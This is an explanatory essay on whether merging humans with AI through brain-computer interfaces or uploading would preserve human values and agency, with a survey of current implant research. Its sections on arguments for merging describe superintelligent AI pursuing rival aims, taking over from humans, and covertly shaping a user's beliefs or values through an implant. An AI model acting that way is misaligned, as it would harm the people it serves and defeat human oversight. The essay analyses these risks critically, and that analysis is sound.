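# Would merging with machines preserve human values and agency as AI grows more capable?

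## What would it mean for humans to merge with machines?

Merging with machines means coupling a person and a computer system so closely that the two think or act as one. In current use, the machine is nearly always an AI system. The idea belongs to transhumanism. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022) describes it as a recent ideology whose followers want to overcome human physical and mental limits with technology. The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957, in an essay that focused on the inner life and didn't discuss machines. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who championed freezing dead bodies for later revival, introduced machines in the 1960s by suggesting that a human self might continue after death on something other than a biological body. Transhumanists have since pursued two different projects, improving the body and moving the mind onto computers, and talk of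 merging draws on both.

Technology founders have taken up the idea, which they call "The Merge". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that one company, Merge Labs, has $252 million in funding. OpenAI invested in the seed round, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience".

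A mission of that kind doesn't specify what happens to the person. The idea was already vague before the company existed. In the essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a clear public account of how a person and an AI would merge and found none. "Merging" could mean at least three things: an AI might do some of a person's thinking, a person might do some of an AI's, or technology might make the person smarter without involving an AI.

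### From a phone to an upload

Ruth is an imaginary biologist who works on malaria vaccines. She avoids animal experiments wherever she can, intends to make all her findings free to read, and likes to choose her own problems. Over twenty years she takes one upgrade after another, each for a sensible reason: her colleagues already have it, her memory is getting worse, or the next problem is too big for her. The table orders her upgrades by physical closeness.

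| Form of integration | What it joins | Which way information flows | Can she disconnect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use of an external AI assistant | A person and software on a phone or computer | Both ways, through eyes, ears, voice and hands | Yes, at any moment, though her own skills may have faded |
| Interface with read access | A brain and a computer that records its activity | Brain to machine; replies still come through the senses | Yes, but taking out an implant means surgery |
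| Interface with write access | A brain and a computer that changes its activity | Machine to brain, and usually back again | She can stop the stimulation; some effects may outlast it |
| Gradual replacement | Living brain tissue and artificial parts | Both ways, inside the brain | No: the tissue that did the work is gone |
| Uploading | A mind and the computer that runs it | Out of the brain once; after that the whole mind is on the machine | Only if the original brain still exists, and then there are two of her |

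Ruth's first upgrade is an assistant that she consults all day about protocols, drafts and statistics. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, class such systems as AI advisors, along with decision support for doctors and automated financial planners. Some philosophers would call this a merger under the right conditions, though few other people would. The extended mind thesis holds that an outside object can become part of a person's mind. Andy Clark, who helped originate the thesis, sets three conditions: the person can rely on having the resource and typically uses it, she accepts what it gives her more or less automatically, and she can access it easily when she needs it. Erler and Müller imagine a man called Theodore who carries a moral adviser on his phone and follows its advice without hesitation. On Clark's conditions, the adviser's moral reasoning is arguably Theodore's own. They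 also point out that this argument depends on the extended mind thesis, which remains controversial.

Others treat the boundary as a matter of degree. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, places people's relations with AI systems such as chatbots and generative tools on a scale from separate to merged. The position paper *AI as Part of Self* (2026) goes further, arguing that the self is a model built by the brain, with boundaries that can move, and that using a personalised AI for a long time therefore really extends the self. Whether or not this is right, people can depend on a machine without being physically joined to it. Theodore relies on his adviser for everything but has no implant, while a patient who moves a cursor with an implant may rely on AI for almost nothing else.

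Next Ruth gets a brain-computer interface (BCI). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), describes BCIs as electronic systems, implanted in the brain or worn on the head, that let people control computers and other devices with brain signals. These systems have read access to the brain. They record its activity, and software, often AI, interprets it. Ruth can now call up a paper or start an instrument without touching anything. The answer still appears on a screen, where she can read it and decide that it is wrong. Whether she can stop using the BCI depends partly on other people, since GAO lists ownership of brain data and long-term support for people with implants among the open problems.

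A device with write access changes brain activity directly, without a screen in between. Doctors already do this when they use deep brain stimulation to treat symptoms of depression, an example from Smedley's (2025) account of UNESCO's new standard on neurotechnology. A "bi-directional" BCI both records and stimulates. Reading a sentence also changes Ruth's brain, but she can recognize it as a claim, consider its source, and doubt it. A stimulation pulse may alter her mood or attention without presenting her with anything to accept or refuse.

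Gradual replacement and uploading remain hypothetical. In gradual replacement, surgeons would swap parts of Ruth's ageing brain for artificial ones, a little at a time, while she went on working. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) contrasts this with the "add-on" approach, which attaches something new to an intact brain, and rates add-ons as the more scalable answer to AI because the brain's own limits constrain them less. In uploading, a computer would run a copy or a continuation of Ruth's mind. Which of the two it would be depends on which theory of personal identity is right. An upload differs from an AI system that has learned to write and talk like Ruth from her papers and messages. Such a system reproduces her outward behaviour but may not reproduce any of the thinking behind it, so niplav would trust it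 much less than an emulation of her brain in situations unlike those it had learned from.

### A cleverer person or a person plus an AI

Augmentation is the use of technology to raise someone's abilities above what they would be without it. Merging with AI, if it works as its advocates hope, is one form of augmentation, but many other forms do not involve merging. People who argue about the subject easily confuse the two.

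Suppose an implant lets Ruth hold eleven items in mind at once instead of seven. The implant has no aims or plans of its own, so she thinks better and all the goals involved are still hers. Drugs and genetic changes, if they worked, would be similar. A different implant might connect her to an AI that plans her experiments. She could then do more each time the developer improved the AI, with no further change to her brain, which is why merging attracts people who worry about falling behind. But the AI may have been trained to pursue goals that aren't Ruth's, and those goals would now be part of the combined system. The memory implant avoids this problem but doesn't offer the same open-ended growth in ability.

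Erler and Müller draw a related distinction between an enhancement, which alters how a person functions, and a mere tool. A calculator gives Ruth the right product without making her any better at arithmetic. So she might do far more with a machine while her unaided abilities stay the same or decline from lack of practice. The more intimate forms of integration don't fit this distinction neatly, because an artificial memory region or a complete upload changes the material that Ruth runs on but need not bring in any AI, which someone would still have to connect.

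If someone does, the next question is what Ruth contributes. niplav distinguishes three arrangements. She might supply values, with the AI showing her possible outcomes, reading how desirable she finds each one, and looking for a way to reach the best. She might do some of the thinking, such as long-range planning, while the AI handles the short steps. Or she might be able to overrule what the AI is about to do. Ruth has merged with an AI in all three cases, but they give her very different amounts of power.

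### Alignment, oversight and superintelligence

The usual alternative to merging is to keep AI systems separate and make them safe. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) follows Ngo and colleagues in defining alignment as the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue goals that match human values or interests. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a much weaker sense, in which a system is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. The phrase "human values" also leaves open whose values count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes in its definition of misalignment that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI in Ruth's head could therefore match its manufacturer's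 intentions perfectly while matching hers poorly.

Oversight is people's ability to understand, check and correct what an AI system does. It is a safeguard for when alignment has failed, or when nobody can tell whether it has. It does not require people to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats that as impossible once AI agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends human decisions at set points, with more scrutiny of actions that are risky or hard to reverse. Other AI systems may do some of the checking. In Ruth's laboratory, the assistant would order reagents on its own but wait for her decision before releasing anything alive.

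A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Erler and Müller quote, doesn't specify how it is built, so an enhanced human or an upload could qualify as well as a pure AI system. Erler and Müller distinguish this from superhuman skill in a single domain, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero has. An AI that surpasses Ruth only at predicting protein shapes leaves her most of her job, but her role is much less obvious if it surpasses her at everything, including choosing what to work on.

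### Two senses of preserving values, three of preserving agency

Suppose that after some years with her implants Ruth no longer minds experiments on monkeys. Has she lost a value?

Requiring people to keep the same values is too strict a standard for preserving them, since people change their minds about moral questions throughout their lives, often rightly. A looser standard allows any change that the person would endorse, but the answer may depend on whether they are asked before or after the change. Afterwards, Ruth endorses her new view, because endorsing a view is part of holding it. If a device produced the view, her approval is poor evidence that nothing went wrong, because the device may also have shaped the judgment behind that approval. A more demanding test is whether Ruth would endorse the change beforehand if she were told how it would come about. She might well accept "you will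 read the welfare studies and find the case weaker than you thought". She would probably reject "a setting that steadies your concentration will also dull your distress". A change of the kind she would reject is value drift, meaning that her values have moved in a direction she did not choose.

Designers have to choose between these standards even for a moral adviser that runs on a phone. According to Erler and Müller, Savulescu and Maslen propose an adviser that starts from the user's stated values and works out what they imply. This keeps the values fixed, along with any mistakes in how she stated them. Lara and Deckers instead propose an adviser that questions the user as Socrates might, so that her views can change through her own reasoning.

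Agency is the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them effectively. It includes the feeling of being the author of one's actions, which advocates of merging often describe. In a 2017 essay on Musk's company Neuralink, quoted by niplav, Tim Urban reports Musk's expectation that when the AI in your head solves a problem, you will feel that you solved it. You might feel that way without being in control. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes an AI layer between brain signals and the outside world that could start a movement from patterns in neural activity before the user has consciously committed to it. If the movement is roughly what the user was about to do anyway, they may never notice that the AI started it before they had decided.

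Being in control of a system means that it would have acted differently had the person decided differently, and that she can stop it. The decision must also be her own. Bengio and colleagues include this in their definition of human autonomy, which covers forming one's beliefs, values and goals as well as acting on them, free of undue outside influence and with real options to choose from.

Even a person with real control may make no difference to the result. Ruth may be able to veto every experiment but never find a reason to, because the AI's plans are always better than hers. The vaccine would then have arrived on the same day without her. Some people would be fine with that, as they are when they hire a good accountant, but Ruth likes to choose her own problems and would feel a loss. In practice, an institution in a hurry also has little reason to keep a slow human step that never changes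 anything.

### The parts of the question

Whether merging would preserve human values and agency therefore involves several questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Someone must still exist after Ruth's upgrades, and that person must be Ruth, in whatever sense of survival is worth caring about. She could survive with different values, as people do after conversions and some brain injuries, while a copy could hold all her values without being her. She could also survive with her values intact but leave every decision to the machine and simply be pleased with the results. Or she could be in control in every sense and still add nothing to what the AI would have done alone.

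One of Ruth's colleagues might refuse the first implant or be unable to pay for it. Even if merging goes perfectly for Ruth, he would still have to live and compete with whatever she has become.

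## Why might merging prevent a split between humans and AI?

People who argue for merging mostly worry about what will happen if AI systems become far more capable than people and stay separate from them. People would then share the world with something stronger whose aims may differ from theirs. Advocates hope to avoid this by having people join with AI before then, so that there won't be two sides.

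### From forecast to strategy

The early versions of this idea were forecasts more than proposals. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of merging in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects people to extend their brains gradually with artificial computing, so that their thinking becomes a hybrid and eventually most of it is artificial. In this picture, nobody has to face a rival intelligence, because the new intelligence grows out of existing people.

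In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a world where machines more intelligent than humans design better machines, which design better ones still. He sees four options for humans in that world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He judges them by human self-interest, which quickly rules out extinction. In isolation, humans and AI systems have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Chalmers thinks many people would dislike shutting themselves off from progress elsewhere. In inferiority, the two groups share a world and humans are the lesser one. He doubts this could work when the machines run so much faster than people, and he thinks it would make human lives less significant even if it did. Inferiority would be more attractive if the AI systems cared about human happiness above everything else, but he would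 still much rather be their peer.

That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. They might enhance their brains, or emulate their brains on computers and then enhance the emulations. Chalmers writes that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely, through gradual replacement or uploading, to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems.

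Chalmers reaches integration mainly by ruling out the other three options, so his case is weaker for anyone who minds them less. Someone content to live as the well-treated inferior of a kind superintelligence has little reason to give up her brain. Chalmers also claims only that integration serves our self-interest. If the choice is between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species, he thinks moral considerations could favor either.

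### Musk's third layer and Altman's one team

Elon Musk made an engineering version of the argument in interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), where he told the blogger Tim Urban that slow communication keeps people and AI apart. Someone using a phone can express her thoughts only as fast as she can move two thumbs. A much faster AI has little reason to wait for her, so it will carry on by itself. Musk believes that the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on us.

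Musk's remedy is a connection fast enough for the AI to become a third layer of the mind. In Urban's simplified picture, the mind already has a limbic system, which produces hunger, fear and other urges, and a cortex, which reasons. People experience the limbic system's urges as their own. Musk thinks an AI layer could likewise feel like part of you, and Urban adds that if it objected to your plan at work, you would experience the objection as your own thinking. Urban has gone back and forth on this idea. One night it made sense to him that the AI would be him, but the next day it seemed like something he would be talking to.

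Musk's second argument is about power and doesn't depend on how the AI feels from the inside. He fears both that an AI might go rogue and that a small group might monopolise AI. If everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, he argues, billions of human-AI pairs would decide the future collectively, and no single person or machine could easily dominate the rest. He told Urban that it would be great if everyone came from Krypton, but that a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be a problem. This is an argument for spreading AI widely, so an implant would help only if it spread power better than an AI on everyone's phone would.

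Urban asked whether even a whole-brain interface would be enough, given how much faster computers are. Musk conceded that it wouldn't solve every problem but called it "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. He also said that people who fail to merge may end up as something like house cats, and then that this would be a good outcome, though Chalmers would classify it as inferiority.

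In the same year, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have. He reasoned that humans and AI will both want to be the dominant species on the planet and beyond, so he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

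Altman wants one team whose members all care about everyone else's well-being. His idea of a merge includes both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot. Electrodes don't make anyone care about others. A chatbot friend is still a separate party, so if the friendship prevents conflict, it does so because the chatbot cares about people, and an AI could do that without merging.

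### Keeping up with AI

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, is less worried about war. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, written around the start of 2024, he expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. These systems will work for us, but they will also deal with one another in ways too complex for us to follow in detail. Ball worries about how people could keep control of such a world even if no AI meant them harm.

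Governments could try to limit AI instead. Ball thinks hard limits would require policing software worldwide, by force if necessary, or putting every AI data centre under some global authority. He doesn't expect that to happen, at least for now, so he cheers on the people developing brain augmentation, which he considers "likely the only way" to keep up.

Like Altman, Ball expects the merge to happen gradually, but he looks mainly to non-invasive devices, such as earbuds that might one day read electrical activity from the brain. He suggests that with enough brain data, an AI might express what you want better than you can, for example by turning a loose web of ideas in your head into an essay in seconds. He compares this with writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible and profoundly changed how people think without attaching anything to them. He even allows that a breakthrough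 in user interface design might be all we need. If so, people could stay in control through augmentation alone, with no AI inside the system that makes decisions.

The latest and most urgent version of this argument is *Phase Lock*, a manifesto that the investor Saturnin Pugnet (2026) published on 2 October. He argues that AI is becoming more capable much faster than people are becoming better at directing, understanding and governing it, and that they are still trying to steer it through keyboards, screens and clicks. He calls this the bandwidth problem and sees two responses. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, while "alignment-by-integration" couples human values and intentions to it directly. He believes that control can hold for the next few years but that only integration will last. He warns that humanity has a brief "Phase Lock Window" in which it can still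 set the terms, after which people will be permanently out of the loop.

Pugnet gives brain-computer interfaces three functions:

- The brain provides a blueprint for the architecture of an aligned intelligence.
- Brain recordings provide training data, so that an AI can learn what people intend and value directly, without having to infer it from the things they write and make.
- Faster interfaces widen the channel between mind and machine, and eventually expand what the mind itself can do.

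Only the last of these requires anyone to merge. Engineers could copy features of the brain's design, or train on recordings from volunteers, and still build an AI entirely separate from people. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* distinguishes merging and enhancement from each other and, as its title suggests, focuses on another use of the technology, collecting data for alignment. Success with the blueprint or the data would help Pugnet's opponents as much as it helped him, because it would make alignment from outside more likely to last.

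His timetable also depends on keeping separate AI systems under control, the approach he expects to fail. People must do this until they develop interfaces that can carry human values into an AI. If control fails in three years and integration takes ten, there will be no AI that people can merge with on acceptable terms.

Even the title is ambiguous, because "phase lock" could also describe humanity following its machines. Pugnet describes phase lock as two systems collapsing into a single frequency, but in both of his examples one side sets the rhythm and the other follows. In electronics, a circuit anchors itself to a master reference, and in neuroscience, neurons align with an outside stimulus.

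Foresight Institute's profile *Saturnin Pugnet* describes him as a former AI and neuroscience researcher, a deep-technology venture capitalist, and a founding member of Worldcoin, now called World. Musk founded the implant company Neuralink, and Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to connect brains and computers without putting implants into brain tissue. Investors and founders in this field benefit when other people think interfaces are urgent. That doesn't make any of these three wrong, but their deadlines deserve some independent checking.

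### The argument in steps

These writers disagree about devices and dates. The argument they have in common runs roughly as follows.

1. AI will come to far surpass unaided humans.
2. If humans and AI are separate parties with rival aims, they will come into conflict, and the humans will lose because they are weaker.
3. People who have joined with AI are not a separate party from it.
4. If people join with AI in small steps, they can keep their values and their control throughout.
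5. So people who join with AI step by step can live with far more capable intelligence without losing to it, and without giving up what they value.

Chalmers defends the prediction about AI's abilities by arguing that AI will reach the human level, then surpass the most intelligent human, then go far beyond that, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100. He measures intelligence by what a system does, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. Ball expects some limit on how intelligent each system can become, but much less of a limit on how many systems there can be. A person could fall far behind a million AI systems that never tire, even if each were only a little more intelligent than she was.

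The premise about conflict depends on what "rival" means, and an AI could be a rival without hating people or wanting to rule them. Chalmers imagines an AI that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and concludes that we couldn't expect humans to survive in the long run. Urban similarly points out that people often harm other species just because the animals are in the way.

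A superintelligence might be benign if Kant was right that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, and if intelligence brings rationality with it. Chalmers leans towards Hume's opposing view, that a mind of any intelligence could want anything at all, but he isn't certain. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Chalmers cites, thinks it is more important for AI systems to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers worries that an AI much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

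Even if both of these premises are true, they don't imply that people should merge with machines. Someone could accept them and conclude that developers should give AI systems aims that don't rival ours, or that nobody should build such systems. An advocate of merging must also show that people who merge are no longer a separate party and that they can merge gradually with their values and control intact, and both claims are much harder to defend.

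### Does joining remove the rival?

Ruth and an AI can form one system without wanting the same things. Rival aims lead to conflict, so a physical connection removes the danger only if it also brings their aims together, and Musk's argument about bandwidth gives no reason to think it would. A fast link might convey Ruth's wishes to the AI more accurately, but it could also let the AI influence her just as quickly.

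Musk compares merging with AI to the link between the limbic system and the cortex, but these two conflict all the time despite the extremely fast connection between them. Wait But Why gives the example of someone eating a ninth sweet in a row despite knowing better. Such conflicts rarely destroy anyone, partly because both parts of the brain depend on the same body, but the AI in Musk's plan runs in the cloud and might keep working without Ruth's body.

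Musk says the AI layer would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system. That could be reassuring, since the cortex spends much of its effort getting people the food, safety and company that their older urges drive them to seek. An AI layer might work just as hard for the cortex. But in the same essay, Urban looks forward to interfaces that help the reasoning part of the brain override those urges. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Urban interviewed, imagines scheduling his hunger for noon and turning down his sugar cravings. An AI in the top position might see Ruth's reluctance to experiment on animals as a craving that should be turned down.

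Even if Ruth and her AI agree about everything, she has merged with only that one system. Other AI systems, with no human in them, may still have aims that rival hers. Musk can reply that billions of merged people would be strong enough to hold those systems off, but they would have to keep pace with machines that aren't slowed by a human brain. Chalmers's remark about the biological core suggests how much they might have to give up to do so.

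### Why small steps are attractive

Gradual change should reveal mistakes while they are still small. Ruth can try an assistant for a year before she considers an implant, and can live with a device that only reads her brain before accepting one that alters it. She never has to stake everything on an untried machine, as people might if a company switched on a separate superintelligence. She chooses each upgrade knowing how the last one went, and if it disappoints her she can, in principle, have it taken out. Ball also likes that nobody has to decide for everyone, since people could merge in different ways, or only a little.

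The process would also begin with Ruth, who already has human values, whereas developers who build an AI from scratch have to find a way to give it those values. Chalmers thinks this is an advantage of systems based on human brains, which would start out sharing our basic values and be easier for us to understand.

But Chalmers says that even a system that starts with values we approve of, human-based or not, might lose them on the way to superintelligence. In a crisis there may be no time to get a successor's values right, and an enhancement may have effects that nobody foresaw. Small steps don't remove this risk, since small losses add up. Suppose each upgrade leaves Ruth caring 1% less about laboratory animals. She would compare herself only with who she was before the latest upgrade, so she would be unlikely to notice any single change. After a hundred upgrades, she would have about 37%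 of her original concern.

Control can fade in the same way. Naam and Urban worked out a series of levels at which a brain might use knowledge from the cloud. At first, you ask for a fact and see the text in your mind. Later, you ask and know the answer a second afterwards. Later still, you know it as soon as you want to, and can't tell whether it came from the cloud or your own memory. Each level is only a little more convenient than the last, but somewhere along the way you stop seeing a claim you could check and simply believe it. Urban worries that a hacker with this kind of access could change how you vote without your ever finding out.

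Whether she chooses freely at each step depends on what happens if she says no. Ball hopes people will be able to opt out of the merge, but this is also his biggest worry, because he expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He concludes that governments will have to protect the ones who refuse. RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) finds that coercion in competitive settings doesn't fit neatly into any current regulatory framework. The argument for merging adds to this pressure, because Musk and Pugnet tell people that those who stay out will become irrelevant.

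People would also have to design and pay for reversibility. RAND recommends that policymakers promote it and a right to refuse. But removing an implant wouldn't give Ruth back skills she had let lapse, or a job that had come to require the implant. And if Chalmers is right that people must eventually give up their biological core to keep up with AI, nobody could reverse that final step.

Gradual merging also takes time, and several of these writers think very little is left. Musk told Urban in 2017 that he had passed over genetics because a human takes twenty years to grow up, and that people without disabilities might be using brain interfaces in about eight to ten years. Nine years later, RAND reports that no commercially available interface has robustly augmented anyone beyond normal human abilities under real-world conditions. If there is as little time as Pugnet thinks, people may have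 to take large steps quickly, and would lose much of the safety that made gradual merging attractive.

The most awkward evidence comes from Altman. To show that the merge has already begun, he says that our phones "control us", social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. People adopted these technologies in small steps, choosing each phone and app, and could have given up any of them. Yet Altman found himself "extremely addicted" to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. He also says that people might miss this kind of change as it happens because gradual processes are hard to notice.

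He doesn't present phones as a merge that went well, and says we still have to work out what a successful one looks like. A defender of merging could add that feeds promote whatever their creators design them to promote, and that a device designed to serve its user would be better for her. That may be true, but her protection would then come from the aim its makers gave the device, and she would need that protection whether she carried the device or had it implanted.

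## How far can brains and computers be joined today?

Musk's argument calls for a link so fast that an AI feels like part of the person using it. Most of today's links are for people who are paralysed or unable to speak. Nearly all of these links only work out which movement a person is attempting and turn it into a command for a computer.

### From an attempted movement to a command

When a man with a broken neck tries to move his hand, the neurons in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire, but the signal never reaches the hand. An implanted BCI picks up that signal in the brain.

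First, a surgeon puts electrodes near those neurons. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* describes Neuralink's version, in which an implant sits in the skull and a surgical robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. Each time a neuron fires, the voltage around it jumps for about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close enough detects this jump, called a spike. The system counts the spikes at each electrode over a short interval, such as a fiftieth of a second.

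A program called a decoder then turns the counts into a command. In the simplest kind, the cursor's horizontal speed is a weighted sum:

speed = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the number of spikes at the first electrode and a₁ is that electrode's weight. If the neurons there fire more when the man tries to move right, the weight is positive. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. To find the weights, the man tries to follow a target around the screen, and the software calculates which weights best predict where he was trying to go. Newer decoders use neural networks instead of a sum, but they also learn from examples of what the user was trying to do.

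Once the decoder is running, the man sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, as he would with an unfamiliar mouse. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French digest of the company's announcements, reports that participants begin by trying to move a hand, and that after a few minutes they stop thinking about it and the cursor goes where they want.

The decoder's weights don't stay accurate for long. Electrodes shift slightly, some neurons drop out of range, and the brain's own activity changes, so the user has to stop and recalibrate it. Sometimes the hardware also comes loose, as when several threads pulled back from the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient. He still set a personal speed record 133 days after surgery with only 15% of his electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Neuralink changed its methods afterwards,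 and Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

Neuralink now hopes to reduce calibration by training its software on more than 50,000 hours of old recordings. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes one experiment in which engineers moved a model from one participant to another, keeping 99% of its parameters fixed, and it still did better than the second person's existing decoder. One pair of people isn't much evidence, but if the result holds for others, a new user could start with a decoder that is already mostly trained.

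None of this requires the computer to know what anyone is thinking about. It has to know which way he is trying to move.

### What patients can do with an implant

Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. On the last day of 2025, Musk posted that the company would start high-volume production in 2026 and almost entirely automate the surgery (quoted in *Elon Musk*, Becker's Hospital Review). By late November 2026, the company counted "30+" participants, roughly ten more than in January.

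That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implanted BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to support an application for approval. Silverman points out that the implant is still experimental, and that even a successful trial wouldn't automatically allow the company to sell it.

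The implants can make a great difference to the people who have them. Arbaugh has gone back to university to study neuroscience. A medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day, and a participant named Nick has fed himself with a robotic arm. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events linked to the device. These reports all come from the company, which chooses what to announce.

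University researchers have published more detail on typing. Smithsonian magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* describes a trial by the BrainGate research group in which two paralysed people attempted 30 different finger movements, each standing for a key on an ordinary keyboard. A language model then tidied the output. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives the faster participant's best speed as 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences, and both people used the system at home.

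The faster typist had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. The slower one had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares their system with BrainGate's earlier one, which decoded attempted handwriting and reached 90 characters a minute. The new record, set several years later, is about a fifth faster. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute from participants who imagine moving their fingers, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and it is aiming for 140 in a trial that decodes speech.

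Speech is faster than typing for most people, and decoders can take advantage of this by recording from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco decoded the attempted speech of Ann, a woman who had a brainstem stroke more than 18 years earlier, at 78 words a minute. Her usual device, which tracks small movements, gave her at most 14. Natural conversation runs at about 110 to 150, according to Fakty's *Важко паралізована після інсульту змогла заговорити завдяки новій цифровій технології*. Ann's decoder had a vocabulary of about a thousand words and got roughly a quarter of them wrong. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis reported a slower but much more accurate system, which reached 97.5% accuracy with a vocabulary of 125,000 words for a man with ALS who conversed at about 32 words a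 minute. Each of these results comes from one person.

Other companies are trying to make the procedure less invasive. Synchron pushes a mesh of electrodes through a vein until it lies beside the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. The electrodes stay inside the blood vessel, which limits how much detail they can pick up. Merge Labs, in which OpenAI invested in January 2026, plans to replace electrodes with molecules that interact with neurons, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, which travels deeper into tissue than light. Subsense, which Ray Kurzweil advises, hopes to reach neurons with nanoparticles and without surgery. Both plans rely on different technology, so the typing and speech results above don't show how well they would work.

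### Measuring the speed of an interface

Words per minute is a poor way to compare a keyboard with a cursor, or a vocabulary of fifty words with one of fifty thousand. Engineers often use the information transfer rate. If a user picks one of N options and the system gets it right with probability P, each selection conveys

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits.

The first term is the number of bits each selection would convey if the system made no mistakes, such as one bit for a choice between two options and two bits for a choice among four. When the system does make mistakes, the other two terms are negative and subtract the information lost. If the system performs at chance, they cancel the first term and B is zero.

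When a user chooses from 36 letters and digits on a screen and the system is right 90% of the time, each selection conveys about 4.19 bits, compared with 5.17 if the system made no errors. At ten selections a minute, the user communicates about 42 bits a minute, or 0.7 bits a second. If accuracy falls to 70%, each selection conveys only 2.75 bits.

The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, which describes English poorly. If we treat BrainGate's keyboard as 30 equally likely keys and ignore errors, 110 characters a minute comes to about 9 bits a second. But anyone who has read "the malaria vacc" can guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that each letter of ordinary English adds only about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. By that estimate, typing English at the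 same speed conveys less than 2 bits a second.

The claim that Neuralink's users have caught up with able-bodied people rests on a cursor test in which people click on target squares in a grid, where every square is equally likely to be the target. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct click conveys nearly 10 bits, so one correct click a second would score nearly 10 bits a second. Tesla North reports that able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, that several participants have reached this range, and that one of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. That is remarkable for a man who can't use his hands, but it compares the company's best users with typical mouse users, and only at pointing at squares.

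Paradromics' *Clinical Study* gives a benchmark of more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant, with a total delay of 56 milliseconds. The bit rate measures how much information the hardware can collect, not how fast a patient could talk. The company is right, though, that delay deserves more attention than it gets. Two systems with the same words per minute can feel very different if one pauses before every sentence, and an edited video can hide the pause.

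### Would a faster connection speed up thought?

Musk's remedy assumes that people have much more in their heads than they can type with their thumbs. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech challenged this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They surveyed tasks as different as typing, playing video games and memorising cards, and found that people process information at about 10 bits a second in all of them.

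Typing shows how the estimate works. An excellent typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits a second. The estimate leaves out the many things the typist's fingers do that don't change the text, such as hitting a key slightly harder than necessary.

Some of Zheng and Meister's examples don't depend on finger speed, which an advocate of merging will blame for the low rates. In a blindfolded Rubik's cube contest, a competitor studies a scrambled cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about five and a half seconds, during which his hands weren't slowing him down, so his rate was roughly 12 bits a second.

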